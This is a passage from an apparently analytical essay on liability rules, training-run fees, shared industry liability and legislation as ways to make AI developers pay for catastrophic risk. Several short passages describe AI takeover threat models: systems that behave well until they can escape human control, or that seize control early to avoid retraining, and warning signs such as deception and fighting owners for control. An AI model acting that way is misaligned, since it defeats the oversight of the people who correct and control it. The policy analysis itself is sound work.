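Suppose this deployment has a 20% chance of causing a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. If the court would award $5 billion, the developer's expected payment is only $1 billion. The award would have to be $25 billion to raise the expected payment to the full $5 billion.

Weil's formula produces the right award if courts use CT as he defines it. If the near miss would do $50 million of harm, the developer should have expected 20% of that, or $10 million, in compensable harm. The victims' actual harm is five times that expected harm, so the formula multiplies the $5 billion by five. But *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* also suggests estimating CT by adding up the harm the system has actually done. CT is then $50 million, and the award falls to $5 billion. The $2 billion award in the clinical trial example is too low for the same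 reason, unless a near miss was certain.

A developer worth $20 billion cannot pay $25 billion, so it is again judgment-proof, even in the lawsuit meant to solve that problem. A company can pay the correct award only if N is no more than its assets multiplied by the chance of a near miss, which is $4 billion for this developer. In the earlier example of a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, the expected loss was $80 billion. With a 20% chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $400 billion, about twice the money Anthropic had after its share sale.

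Insurance could fill a small gap between the damages and what a developer could pay. The developer worth $20 billion would need $5 billion of cover, and a fair premium would be $1 billion. Weil would make such insurance compulsory. But if insurers will sell one company no more than about $20 billion of cover, the developer could pay at most $40 billion. Some American states also forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so those laws would have to change.

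Within these limits, near-miss damages can rise with the size of the catastrophe, which ordinary damages cannot do. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under ordinary strict liability, it would choose the more profitable way, since either disaster would take everything it has.

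With a 20% chance of a near miss, the correct awards would be $50 billion for the safer release and $250 billion for the riskier one. A developer with $200 billion would expect to pay $10 billion in the first case and $40 billion in the second, so it would choose the riskier release only if that earned at least $30 billion more. The expected harm actually differs by $40 billion, which makes the incentive too weak but far better than none.

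### Hanson's fixed formula

Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* had earlier proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages for accidents that resemble the start of an AI takeover. His damages do not depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. If H is the harm to the victims, the AI's owner pays

D = (M + H) × F^k

where k is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, and lawmakers choose M and F in advance. (Hanson writes N for k.) There are eight warning signs: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others.

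Suppose M is $1 million and F is 5. In the clinical trial case, H is $10 million. If the court finds two warning signs, agency and deception, the company owes $275 million. If it also finds that the system could do a wide range of tasks, the company owes $1.4 billion. If it finds negligent monitoring as well, the company owes $6.9 billion.

Hanson wanted a policy that people who disagree about the danger could all accept, because it would cost little if the danger proved small. They would then need to argue only about the values of M and F. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers the danger extreme, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. One respondent first saw it as almost a total ban on advanced AI research, but came to prefer it to a pause, with compulsory insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious companies.

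Weil thinks the formula is harder to apply than it looks. Many of the warning signs are matters of degree, and a court would have to classify a system that partly improves itself as either self-improving or not. In the example, each such decision multiplies the damages by five. The formula also gives every sign equal weight, although fighting for control is surely more alarming than being able to do many tasks. Choosing F still requires a rough idea of how dangerous these systems are.

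Weil accepts that a simple formula would be valuable if it gave roughly the same answers as his own. A legislature could then require juries to follow it, but he does not think researchers know enough to write one yet.

Hanson and Weil both doubt that victims should keep all the money. Someone who could collect $20 million for a $100,000 injury might exaggerate the injury or even seek it out. Hanson would spread most of the extra money among a much wider group, and Weil would put part of it into a fund for AI safety.

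### Catastrophes that come without warning

Some AI systems might cause no near misses because they behave well until they can escape human control, which would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand. As the chance of a near miss falls, the correct award rises. If the expected uncollectable harm is $5 billion, the correct award is $25 billion when the chance is 20%, $500 billion when it is 1%, and $5 trillion when it is 0.1%. Well before that chance reaches zero, the award exceeds what any developer could pay.

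Weil replies that the scheme does not need many lawsuits. If the law is clear in advance, companies will take care because they expect to be sued after a near miss, and if they take enough care there may be no lawsuits at all. He also expects many dangerous systems to reveal themselves. One might pursue only its current task and do nothing to avoid being caught afterwards. Another might try to take control too early, to stop its developer from retraining it and changing its goals.

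These reasons to expect some warnings apply least to a patient and capable system, which is the most dangerous kind. Weil admits he does not know how often catastrophic risks would also cause smaller harms. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he concludes that near-miss damages would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings.

### The reward for preventing only the small accidents

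A developer can reduce its expected damages by making either a catastrophe or near misses less likely. Weil worries that companies might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. His formula largely removes this incentive if a developer can pay any award, because halving the chance of a near miss doubles the award. The incentive remains for a developer that cannot pay the larger award. The table shows the punitive damages in the $5 billion example, in billions of dollars.

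| What the developer does | Correct award | Expected payment if it can pay any award | Expected payment if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Halves the risk of a catastrophe | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Halves only the chance of a near miss | 50 | 5 | 2 |

The developer worth $20 billion saves $1.5 billion by halving the catastrophic risk and $2 billion by halving the chance of a near miss. It would therefore gain more by suppressing near misses, which serve as warnings, even though this leaves the world no safer and removes a chance to learn about the danger.

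A developer could also hide near misses or make them hard to trace. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model and run it privately. If a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, victims may be unable to prove which model it was. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it has records of who used the model. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead a developer to offer the model for download, even though that is more dangerous.

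Ramakrishnan also argues that liability discourages companies from testing their products, because the results can become evidence against them. Near-miss damages could strengthen this effect, since one alarming test might raise N by billions of dollars. Weil's N includes what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, which is meant to stop companies from benefiting from ignorance. But a court would struggle to work out what a test nobody ran would have shown.

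Making it easier to sue would help. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. If such rules raised the chance of a successful lawsuit from 20% to 50%, the correct award in the example would fall from $25 billion to $10 billion, which the developer could pay.

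### Constitutional limits and uncertain juries

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil thinks victims of AI could rarely prove either, but Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the risk. Even then, existing law would not base the award on a catastrophe that never happened.

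The US Constitution is another obstacle. Courts have been reluctant to allow punitive damages many times the victim's compensation, because they consider such awards a violation of due process, the right to fair legal treatment. Weil says some precedents do allow high multiples. The multiple is 200 in his clinical trial example, and it would be 500 for a $25 billion award over a $50 million accident.

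Weil told Filan that courts are unlikely to make these changes. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability. The same reasoning turns $5 billion into $25 billion, but courts did not adopt it. A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which might answer part of the constitutional objection. But legislatures that change liability law usually make it harder to sue, so Weil hopes the change will come when politicians are considering bans or pauses and liability looks moderate by comparison.

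A legislature might also have to change how courts value deaths. The law gives no compensation for what a life was worth to the person who lost it, and a quick, painless extinction would leave no grieving relatives or medical bills. A strictly logical court could therefore set the damages for extinction at zero. Weil doubts that any court would do this, but he would prefer a statute that ruled it out.

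Juries would then have to estimate N. If one expert testifies that a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and another says 1%, their estimates of N differ by a factor of 10,000. Weil replies that juries already choose between opposing experts, and that errors in juries' estimates do little harm if the estimates are right on average. He adds that anyone who regulates AI must also estimate the risk, usually earlier and with less information. A jury at least knows how the system failed, though it must judge the risk as it appeared when the company deployed the system.

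The point about averages holds only if the company can pay. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $45 billion, which gives the correct average of $25 billion. A developer worth $20 billion would pay either $5 billion or $20 billion, an average of $12.5 billion. But it would pay $20 billion if every jury awarded $25 billion, so unpredictable juries weaken its incentive. Trout also suspects that companies facing such uncertain awards would rather spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

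### A fee for each training run

Trout's alternative would charge developers without waiting for a near miss. Any developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would promise to cover the developer's liability for disasters too large for private insurers. An agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate its likelihood in a survey.

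To charge for the whole expected harm, the fee would have to equal the chance of the disaster multiplied by its cost. A 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would mean a fee of $5 billion. The developer worth $20 billion can pay that fee, which is due whether or not anything goes wrong, but it cannot pay $25 billion after a near miss.

In the earlier worked example, a firm with $200 billion spends $1.4 billion on precautions against extinction, when the best level is about $27 billion. If the fee equalled the expected harm and fell as the firm took more care, the firm would spend that amount and then owe a fee of $2 billion. If it took no care, the fee would be $1,600 trillion, so it could not train the model.

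Near-miss damages would achieve this only if near misses were likely enough. Suppose the firm's care does not affect the chance of a near miss. A careless firm would lose its $200 billion in any near miss. If the chance of one is 20%, the expected loss is $40 billion. Care and damages together would cost a careful firm about $29 billion, so the firm would choose to be careful. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss from carelessness is only $20 billion, and the firm would take no care.

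The fee produces this result only if it falls when a developer takes more care, and parts of Trout's design would prevent that. He criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a reactor's power output, so operators could not reduce them by running the reactor more safely. But he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. His sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing. A careful developer would then pay the same fee as a careless one that used the same amount of computing and equally efficient methods.

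Suppose five developers each cause $5 billion of expected harm and each pay the same $5 billion fee, based on their average risk. One of them could halve its own risk by spending $1 billion. That would lower the average by a tenth and its next fee by only $0.5 billion, so it would not spend the money. If experts assessed each developer separately, its fee would fall by $2.5 billion, and the spending would be worthwhile. Trout mentions individual fees, and the proposal needs them to give each developer enough reason to reduce its own risk.

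### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Experts might give careless or dishonest answers, and no one can wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed for questions whose true answers nobody can check. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. People score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

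Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues set out the score, which has two parts. A person's information score is

ln(share who gave the same answer ÷ average prediction of that share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The prediction score is zero if the person predicted everyone's answers perfectly and negative otherwise. For each possible answer, it takes ln(the person's prediction ÷ the actual share), multiplies this by the actual share, and adds up the results.

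Suppose 100 experts rate the risk from a training run as "high" or "low". Forty answer "high", and each predicts that 35% of the group will give that answer. The other 60 answer "low", and each predicts that 20% of the group will answer "high".

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 25% | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
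| Low | 60% | 74% | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |

Rounding explains the small difference in the last row. At $10,000 a point, each person who answered "high" gains about $4,600 and each person who answered "low" loses about $3,100. The gains and losses cancel out, so the government could add a flat payment so that nobody ended up poorer. "High" won even though most people disagreed with it, because it was more popular than the group expected.

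Experts can expect honest answers to score best because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more people to share that belief than an expert who believes it is low will. She therefore thinks the group is underestimating how common her answer is, and that giving it will earn her the best score. This reasoning assumes that the other experts are honest and that the group is very large.

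The payments reward honesty but not accuracy, so the fee will be wrong if all the experts honestly share the same mistake. But the method avoids the problem with bets on extinction, which nobody would be left to collect, because the government can pay everyone as soon as the survey ends.

### Would developers report honestly?

Trout wants developers to take part because they know most about their own systems, but they also want a low fee. Suppose the fee is the average risk estimate of 100 experts, including the developer, multiplied by the $1 trillion a disaster would cost. A developer that believes the risk is 1% but reports zero lowers the average by 0.01 percentage points, which cuts its fee by $100 million.

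One of his remedies is to make the survey payments so large that lying is not worthwhile. In the survey above, someone who believed the risk was high but answered "low" would lose about 0.67 points. To outweigh a $100 million saving, each point would have to be worth about $150 million. Experts who honestly answered "low" would then each lose about $46 million, so few professors would agree to take part.

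The other remedy is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The developer would then have no reason to understate its own risk, but it would have a reason to exaggerate the risk from its rivals, whose fees would still depend on its answers. Trout sees this as an advantage because developers would find it hard to keep an agreement to report low risks, though exaggerated answers would also be dishonest. The scheme would work best if most respondents were independent experts, as he recommends, so that the developers' answers had little effect on the average.

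He would also reward whistleblowers, fine colluding developers, and forbid participants from surveying other experts shortly before the official survey. Participants who already know what others think can predict the answers without revealing their own views. Published surveys of AI researchers could have the same effect, and the government could hardly ban those.

Cvitanic and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method changed people's answers in the intended direction. But organisers usually tell participants that they will do best by answering honestly, without explaining the formula. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would study the formula closely, so results from ordinary surveys may not apply to developers. Lehmann (2024), in a review of such methods, suggests that simpler ones may be easier to test and use.

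### What to do when experts disagree

Even honest experts might disagree widely, and the fee would then depend heavily on how the government combined their estimates. Suppose 45 experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.001%, another 45 put it at 0.1%, and ten put it at 10%. The mean is just over 1%, which gives a fee of about $10.5 billion. The median is 0.1%, which gives a fee of $1 billion, and the geometric mean is 0.02%, which gives a fee of $0.2 billion.

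Trout's proposal does not specify whether to use the mean or the median of the experts' estimates. If every expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the best estimate of expected harm, but the ten most worried experts then account for almost the whole fee, so developers would have strong reasons to dispute who belonged on the panel. The median would be harder to manipulate, but it would leave out the small chance of very large harm that the fee is supposed to cover.

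The government could instead give more weight to experts who score high on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which in theory ranks people by how well informed they are. Cvitanic and colleagues point out that this ranking is guaranteed to be correct only with an infinite number of respondents.

A survey still has some advantages over a jury. It can draw on a hundred experts instead of the few that lawyers pick, and it sets the fee before the developer decides whether to train the model. Trout argues that developers would also learn from the questions which dangers to reduce to lower their fee.

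### How this differs from a plain tax

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity is expected to do to others. A carbon tax is the usual example. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, thinks a similar tax would suit AI badly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks, so a tax on size would penalise careful developers as much as careless ones. He would prefer a "misalignment tax", paid only by companies whose systems turn out to pursue the wrong goals, and he sees liability as a way to create one.

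Trout accepts that his fee is a kind of Pigouvian tax, but it differs from a plain tax on computing in two ways. A survey, normally held every year, would set the fee, whereas a legislature might leave a tax rate unchanged for years. A plain tax would also leave the developer liable for any accident, but in return for the fee, the government would take over liability that private insurers won't cover.

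This promise helps victims, but if the fee stays the same however the developer behaves, the promise makes the developer less careful, as badly priced insurance does. The developer would then be more careful under a plain tax. Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that a badly designed government backstop could create severe moral hazard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that a government could demand security measures and transparency, as well as money, in exchange for covering the largest losses.

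No government would be left to keep the promise after human extinction, so the fee for that risk is a tax whose rate comes from a survey.

A developer might avoid either scheme by moving abroad. Weil notes that the developer would still be liable for harm in countries with strict rules, but that victims might not be able to collect if it had no assets there. A fee on training would be easier to avoid, since a government would find it hard to charge for a training run in another country.

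### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would return some of the fees to the industry to fund safety research, which developers spend too little on because competitors can copy the results. Weil agrees that liability alone would not solve this problem and suggests prizes and other subsidies.

Under Trout's plan, developers would choose which research projects to support, and the government would add money through quadratic financing, a method that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl described in 2019. If the developers' contributions to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

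(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

in total, and the government pays the difference. If one developer gives $5 million, the project gets $5 million and no government money. If five developers give $1 million each, it gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. Broad support therefore attracts far more public money than a large gift from one company.

The formula corrects for the benefit that each developer's money brings to the others. Suppose five developers gain equally from a project. Each receives only a fifth of the benefit, so without help each would give too little. When all five have given the same amount, one more dollar from any of them adds about five dollars to the project. That developer's fifth of the benefit from five dollars is worth about as much as the whole benefit from one dollar, so it has the right incentive to contribute.

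This calculation counts only the benefit to developers. Trout argues that the fees would make developers care about the public's safety too, because research that reduces the risk would also lower their fees. If the fees are too low, or do not depend on safety, developers will prefer research that makes their products more attractive to customers. He expects the projects to need little vetting, but someone would have to make sure that public money did not fund ordinary product development.

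Quadratic financing is also easy to cheat. A developer that secretly divided its $5 million among five companies would turn it into $25 million. Developers could also agree to support one another's favourite projects, whatever their merit. Trout recognises both dangers and calls for basic defences against them. Collusion would be easier among a handful of frontier developers than among thousands of small donors.

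## Making others pay, or requiring approval in advance

Near-miss damages and training fees take a developer's money before a catastrophe happens. Lawmakers could instead let victims collect afterwards from others, such as rival developers, shareholders, lenders or executives. Or they could rely less on payment and forbid companies to release powerful models without permission.

### Rival developers as guarantors

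Friedman proposes "shared residual liability". If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He models this on insurance guaranty associations. American states require insurers to join one, and when a member fails, the others contribute money to pay its customers' claims.

Suppose five developers have $200 billion each, and one causes an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. That developer loses everything, and the other four owe $200 billion each to cover the remaining $800 billion. Victims collect the full $1 trillion, instead of the $200 billion they would get from the responsible developer alone, but all five developers are then bankrupt. If the harm were $16 trillion, like the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States, victims would collect only a sixteenth of it.

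Friedman's scheme therefore raises the first collection threshold from one company's assets to the whole industry's, but it does much less to make the company that causes the accident more careful. In the worked example, a firm with $200 billion spends $1.4 billion on care because it could lose $200 billion. It could still lose only $200 billion under the scheme, so it spends the same unless its rivals press it to change.

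Friedman would make riskier companies pay a larger share of their rivals' unpaid damages. He suggests estimating risk from a company's computing power, its revenue from AI and the number of parameters (adjustable values) in its models. A developer could reduce its share by building smaller models, but not by taking more precautions with a large one.

The scheme could make developers less careful if their rivals had to start paying too soon. Under Friedman's simplest rule, rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has nothing left. He worries that this might destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he also considers having rivals start paying at a fixed amount. If that amount were $100 billion, the firm in the example would have only $100 billion at stake and would spend nothing on care. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan to the firm,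 which would put the rest of its assets back at risk.

### Would rivals watch one another, or collude?

Friedman expects developers to monitor one another because each would share the cost of the others' accidents. In the example, if the careless firm raised its spending on care from $1.4 billion to $4.6 billion, the chance of an accident would fall from 1% to 0.2%. Each of its four rivals would save $1.6 billion in expected payments. The firm would spend an extra $3.2 billion and save half of that in its own expected payments. If the rivals together covered the other $1.6 billion, each would still come out about $1.2 billion ahead.

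To make this deal, the rivals would have to see how carefully the firm worked, but firms that compete this fiercely keep secrets. Each rival would also prefer the other three to pay. Friedman points out that large American law firms have overcome similar problems by forming mutual insurers. A mutual of AI developers, like the one Trout proposes, could offer better terms to members that met higher safety standards.

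The record of guaranty associations is less encouraging. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, found that American property and liability insurers made riskier investments after states created these associations, the opposite of what effective monitoring would produce. The increase in risk was concentrated among insurers owned by shareholders rather than by their customers.

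Part of this result may not carry over to AI. A guarantee gives an insurer's customers less reason to avoid a weak company, which removes a pressure on insurers to be cautious. Strangers injured by an AI system never had that influence over its developer. The study still shows that companies can share one another's losses without policing one another well.

Developers might also cooperate in ways that harm the public. Friedman wants them to agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems, and he would consider exempting such agreements from antitrust law. But large developers could use the same discussions to set standards that newcomers could not afford. They could defend those standards on safety grounds, since a start-up with $1 billion would leave its rivals to pay for almost any serious accident.

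The rivals would owe nothing if the court did not find the first developer liable or nobody discovered that its model had caused the harm. They would gain by helping that developer win in court and by keeping damaging evidence private. Nuclear plant owners had a similar interest when they pressed for a settlement after Three Mile Island.

Under shared liability, a very large accident could also make every developer more reckless at once. Ramakrishnan warns that a company awaiting a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", like any other company close to insolvency. In the example, all five developers would face ruin after one accident, so they might all rush out risky products to try to save themselves.

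The scheme works better for accidents that the industry can survive. If the start-up with $1 billion did $20 billion of harm, four rivals with $200 billion each would owe $4.75 billion apiece. They could pay that and would have good reason to monitor the start-up. The scheme would also need a rule to stop a rich company from putting its AI business in a thinly funded subsidiary that could not help pay for others' accidents.

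*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also favours residual liability, and suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors who buy these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could raise the second threshold, the most that insurance can pay, because they draw on investors' savings as well as insurers' capital. Friedman's scheme would not raise that limit by itself, though a mutual formed in response might.

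### Shareholders and the people who control the company

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes making shareholders liable for a company's unpaid damages in proportion to the shares they own. If a firm with $200 billion did $1,000 billion of harm, $800 billion would remain unpaid, and someone with 0.1% of the shares would owe $800 million.

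This threat would affect the share price long before any accident. In the worked example, if the firm spends $1.4 billion on care, its shareholders together face an expected bill of $8 billion on top of what the firm would lose. If it spends $4.6 billion, that expected bill falls to $1.6 billion. Investors should therefore pay more for the firm if it is more careful, which gives its managers a reason to choose the best level of care. This works only if investors can tell how careful the firm is.

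Shareholders would not have to check whether the others were rich, because nobody would owe more than their own fraction. That answers part of the usual defence of limited liability, though small investors could still lose far more than they put in. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that the right rule depends on facts that are hard to establish, and that defenders of limited liability should have to justify it.

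Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that even under unlimited liability, shareholders could pay only until they went bankrupt. Investors might also try to avoid liability. Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares would pass to people from whom courts could not collect, such as some foreign investors. Alexander argued that individual states would struggle to enforce the rule against shareholders who lived elsewhere, though Congress could do more. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman replied that they had expected the best case for limited liability to rest on something other than the traditional arguments.

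In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki instead proposes making whoever controls a company liable for the harm it does. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit rather than sue thousands of shareholders. Liability would fall on the person in control at the time of the wrongful act, so a founder could not escape it by leaving after the act but before the accident.

This could affect founders strongly. Suppose the founder who controls the firm in the example owns a tenth of its shares and has another $300 billion. An accident would cost the founder $320 billion, but the founder pays only a tenth of the cost of care. A founder who weighed only these sums would have the company spend $6.9 billion on care, more than the best level of $4.6 billion. A founder with no other wealth would have it spend $1.4 billion, as before. The rule's effect therefore depends on how rich the founder is as well as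 on how dangerous the company is.

A court would also have to decide who was in control, which is not obvious at a company like Anthropic, where the founders share power with an independent trust.

### Lenders

Making lenders pay would raise the first threshold by adding their money to the developer's. A lender that could see how the developer behaved would charge a careful developer less interest, much as an insurer that prices by risk would charge it a lower premium. A lender that couldn't see this would charge careful and careless developers the same high rate. In Che and Spier's taxi example, the owner then took no precaution, because the higher repayments left the owner with less to lose.

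American lenders have faced this kind of liability before. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a lender could owe clean-up costs if its role in a borrower's finances suggested it could influence how the borrower handled waste. Congress narrowed lenders' liability in 1996.

A law aimed at lenders would also miss money that developers raise elsewhere. Anthropic has sold shares, and Alphabet can pay for much of its AI work with profits from its other businesses. By contrast, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that if shareholders lose limited liability, accident victims could rank lower in bankruptcy than they do now, since they could collect from shareholders instead.

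### Executives

Making executives personally liable in civil suits lets victims collect from the executives' own wealth as well as the company's, but unless an executive is a billionaire, that adds little compared with the damage from a catastrophe. A company can also weaken the deterrent by promising to reimburse its executives or by insuring them. Hansmann and Kraakman considered wider liability for directors and officers inferior to their own proposal.

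Prison can punish people regardless of how much they own. Suppose the executive in charge owns a tenth of the firm with $200 billion and would give up $10 billion to avoid prison. If conviction were certain after an accident, the executive would have the firm spend $2.2 billion on care instead of $1.4 billion. If the chance of conviction were one in ten, spending would rise only to about $1.5 billion. Prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind, which may be difficult when hundreds of engineers have worked on a model that nobody fully understands.

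Prison sentences also have an upper limit. An executive who expected life in prison for killing one million people would face the same sentence for killing ten million.

| Who else would bear the loss | What this adds to the developer's own assets | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | The rest of the industry's assets | One accident can bankrupt them all |
| Shareholders | Their personal wealth | Personal bankruptcy and owners beyond the courts' reach |
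| The person in control | That person's wealth | One person's fortune |
| Lenders | Their capital | The lenders' own insolvency |
| Executives | Their savings and their liberty | Small fortunes and the length of a life |

Each of these rules raises the first threshold or, in the case of prison, adds a penalty that does not depend on it. None directly raises the amount that insurers can pay, and all of them rely on a court to act after the harm. Human extinction would kill the rivals, shareholders, bankers and executives along with the victims and judges, so extending liability to more people does not help.

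### Laws that make it easier to sue

Most current American proposals on AI liability concern whether victims can win a case, not whether they can collect afterwards. The chance of winning still affects how much a developer has at stake. If the firm with $200 billion thinks victims have only a 25% chance of winning, it expects an accident to cost it $50 billion and spends nothing on care. At 75%, it spends $0.8 billion. Even if a law guaranteed victims a win, the firm would spend no more than $1.4 billion.

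The Trump administration relies mainly on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing law more effective than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to do so.

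Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might not be strong enough. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how a court should divide blame between the developer and the customer who gave an AI agent its instructions. Because Congress has moved slowly, suing under these laws may still be one of the main ways to get compensation soon, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

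Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that in October Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This would help bystanders, who have no contract with the developer. It could make a developer more likely to have to pay damages, but there is no sign that it would increase the amount the developer could pay.

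A bipartisan group of senators wants to add criminal penalties. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models would encourage companies to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply this liability to hacking incidents. Of the American liability proposals, this one depends least on the developer's assets, because people can be imprisoned even if their company is bankrupt. But it would do little about an engineered pandemic unless the pandemic began with a hack.

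Hawley had earlier introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin. It would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over them as they would over a defective toy, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. This would make the company easier to sue, but victims still could not collect if its assets were abroad.

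The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, does more to help victims collect damages. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court can sometimes presume a defect or its effects if the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove them. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A person injured by a robot might therefore collect from a large robot maker even if the company that supplied its AI had failed.

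The directive also lets a country compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, if the liable businesses cannot pay or no longer exist. A country could fund the scheme with a levy on AI companies, which would make it resemble Friedman's. But the directive leaves this to each country, and it covers people's injuries, damaged property and lost data, not the losses of businesses.

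Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute would take similar steps in American states. One would let courts hold developers, distributors and the businesses that deploy a model jointly liable, and would cancel contracts that shift a developer's liability onto smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The other, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would impose strict liability by classing frontier AI as ultra-hazardous. Strict liability does not remove a limit acknowledged in the bill's opening findings, which is that the harm could be more than any victim or downstream business could absorb or insure.

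### The case against broader liability

Some critics think these laws would do more harm than good. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a fuller argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, noting that Congress or the courts have restricted liability for many successful American technologies, including covid vaccines, rocket launches and most software. He fears that exposing software companies to lawsuits could halt their innovation.

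Economics supports part of this concern. A developer captures only some of the benefit of a useful model, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a freely downloadable model that can find weaknesses in software. Criminals could use it to attack systems, but many more people might use it to repair their own. He prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence lets a court consider those benefits.

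Ball would let companies and their customers divide most risks by contract. A reader of his newsletter replied that this does nothing for a bystander, who never agreed to a contract. If the law protects a careless developer from a bystander's claim, the bystander bears a loss they could not have prevented.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that government-approved private bodies certify developers that choose to take part, and that certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In the worked example, this protection can lead a developer to take more care. Without certification, the firm with $200 billion spends $1.4 billion on care, and its expected loss from an accident is $2 billion. It would accept a certificate that required $3 billion of care, because full protection from damages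 would save it $2 billion and the extra care would cost only $1.6 billion. It would turn down a certificate that required $4.6 billion of care.

The bargain works the same way as a lower negligence standard and has the same ceiling of about $3.4 billion in this example. Victims would also lose the right to collect from a certified developer.

Ball agrees with the main criticism of liability for catastrophes, which is that it only weakly encourages companies to prevent them because managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds. He says his contracts would probably not cover catastrophic risks either, and suggests technical standards or collective insurance for those. He therefore disagrees with supporters of liability mostly about smaller accidents.

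### Shavell's case for safety rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability, which makes companies pay after an accident, with rules that tell them in advance what precautions to take. He argued that liability has the advantage when companies know more than the government about their own risks, and that it saves the cost of supervising companies that never cause harm. Rules have the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm, or when victims might never sue, perhaps because they could not trace the harm to its cause.

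A rule can work where liability fails, because the penalty for breaking it does not have to match the harm. Suppose a regulator orders the firm with $200 billion to spend $4.6 billion on care. If the firm obeys, its total expected cost is $5 billion, compared with $3.4 billion if it chooses how much to spend. A fine of slightly more than $1.6 billion is enough to make it obey, provided the regulator always catches violations. The firm can easily pay that fine, although it could not pay $1,000 billion in damages.

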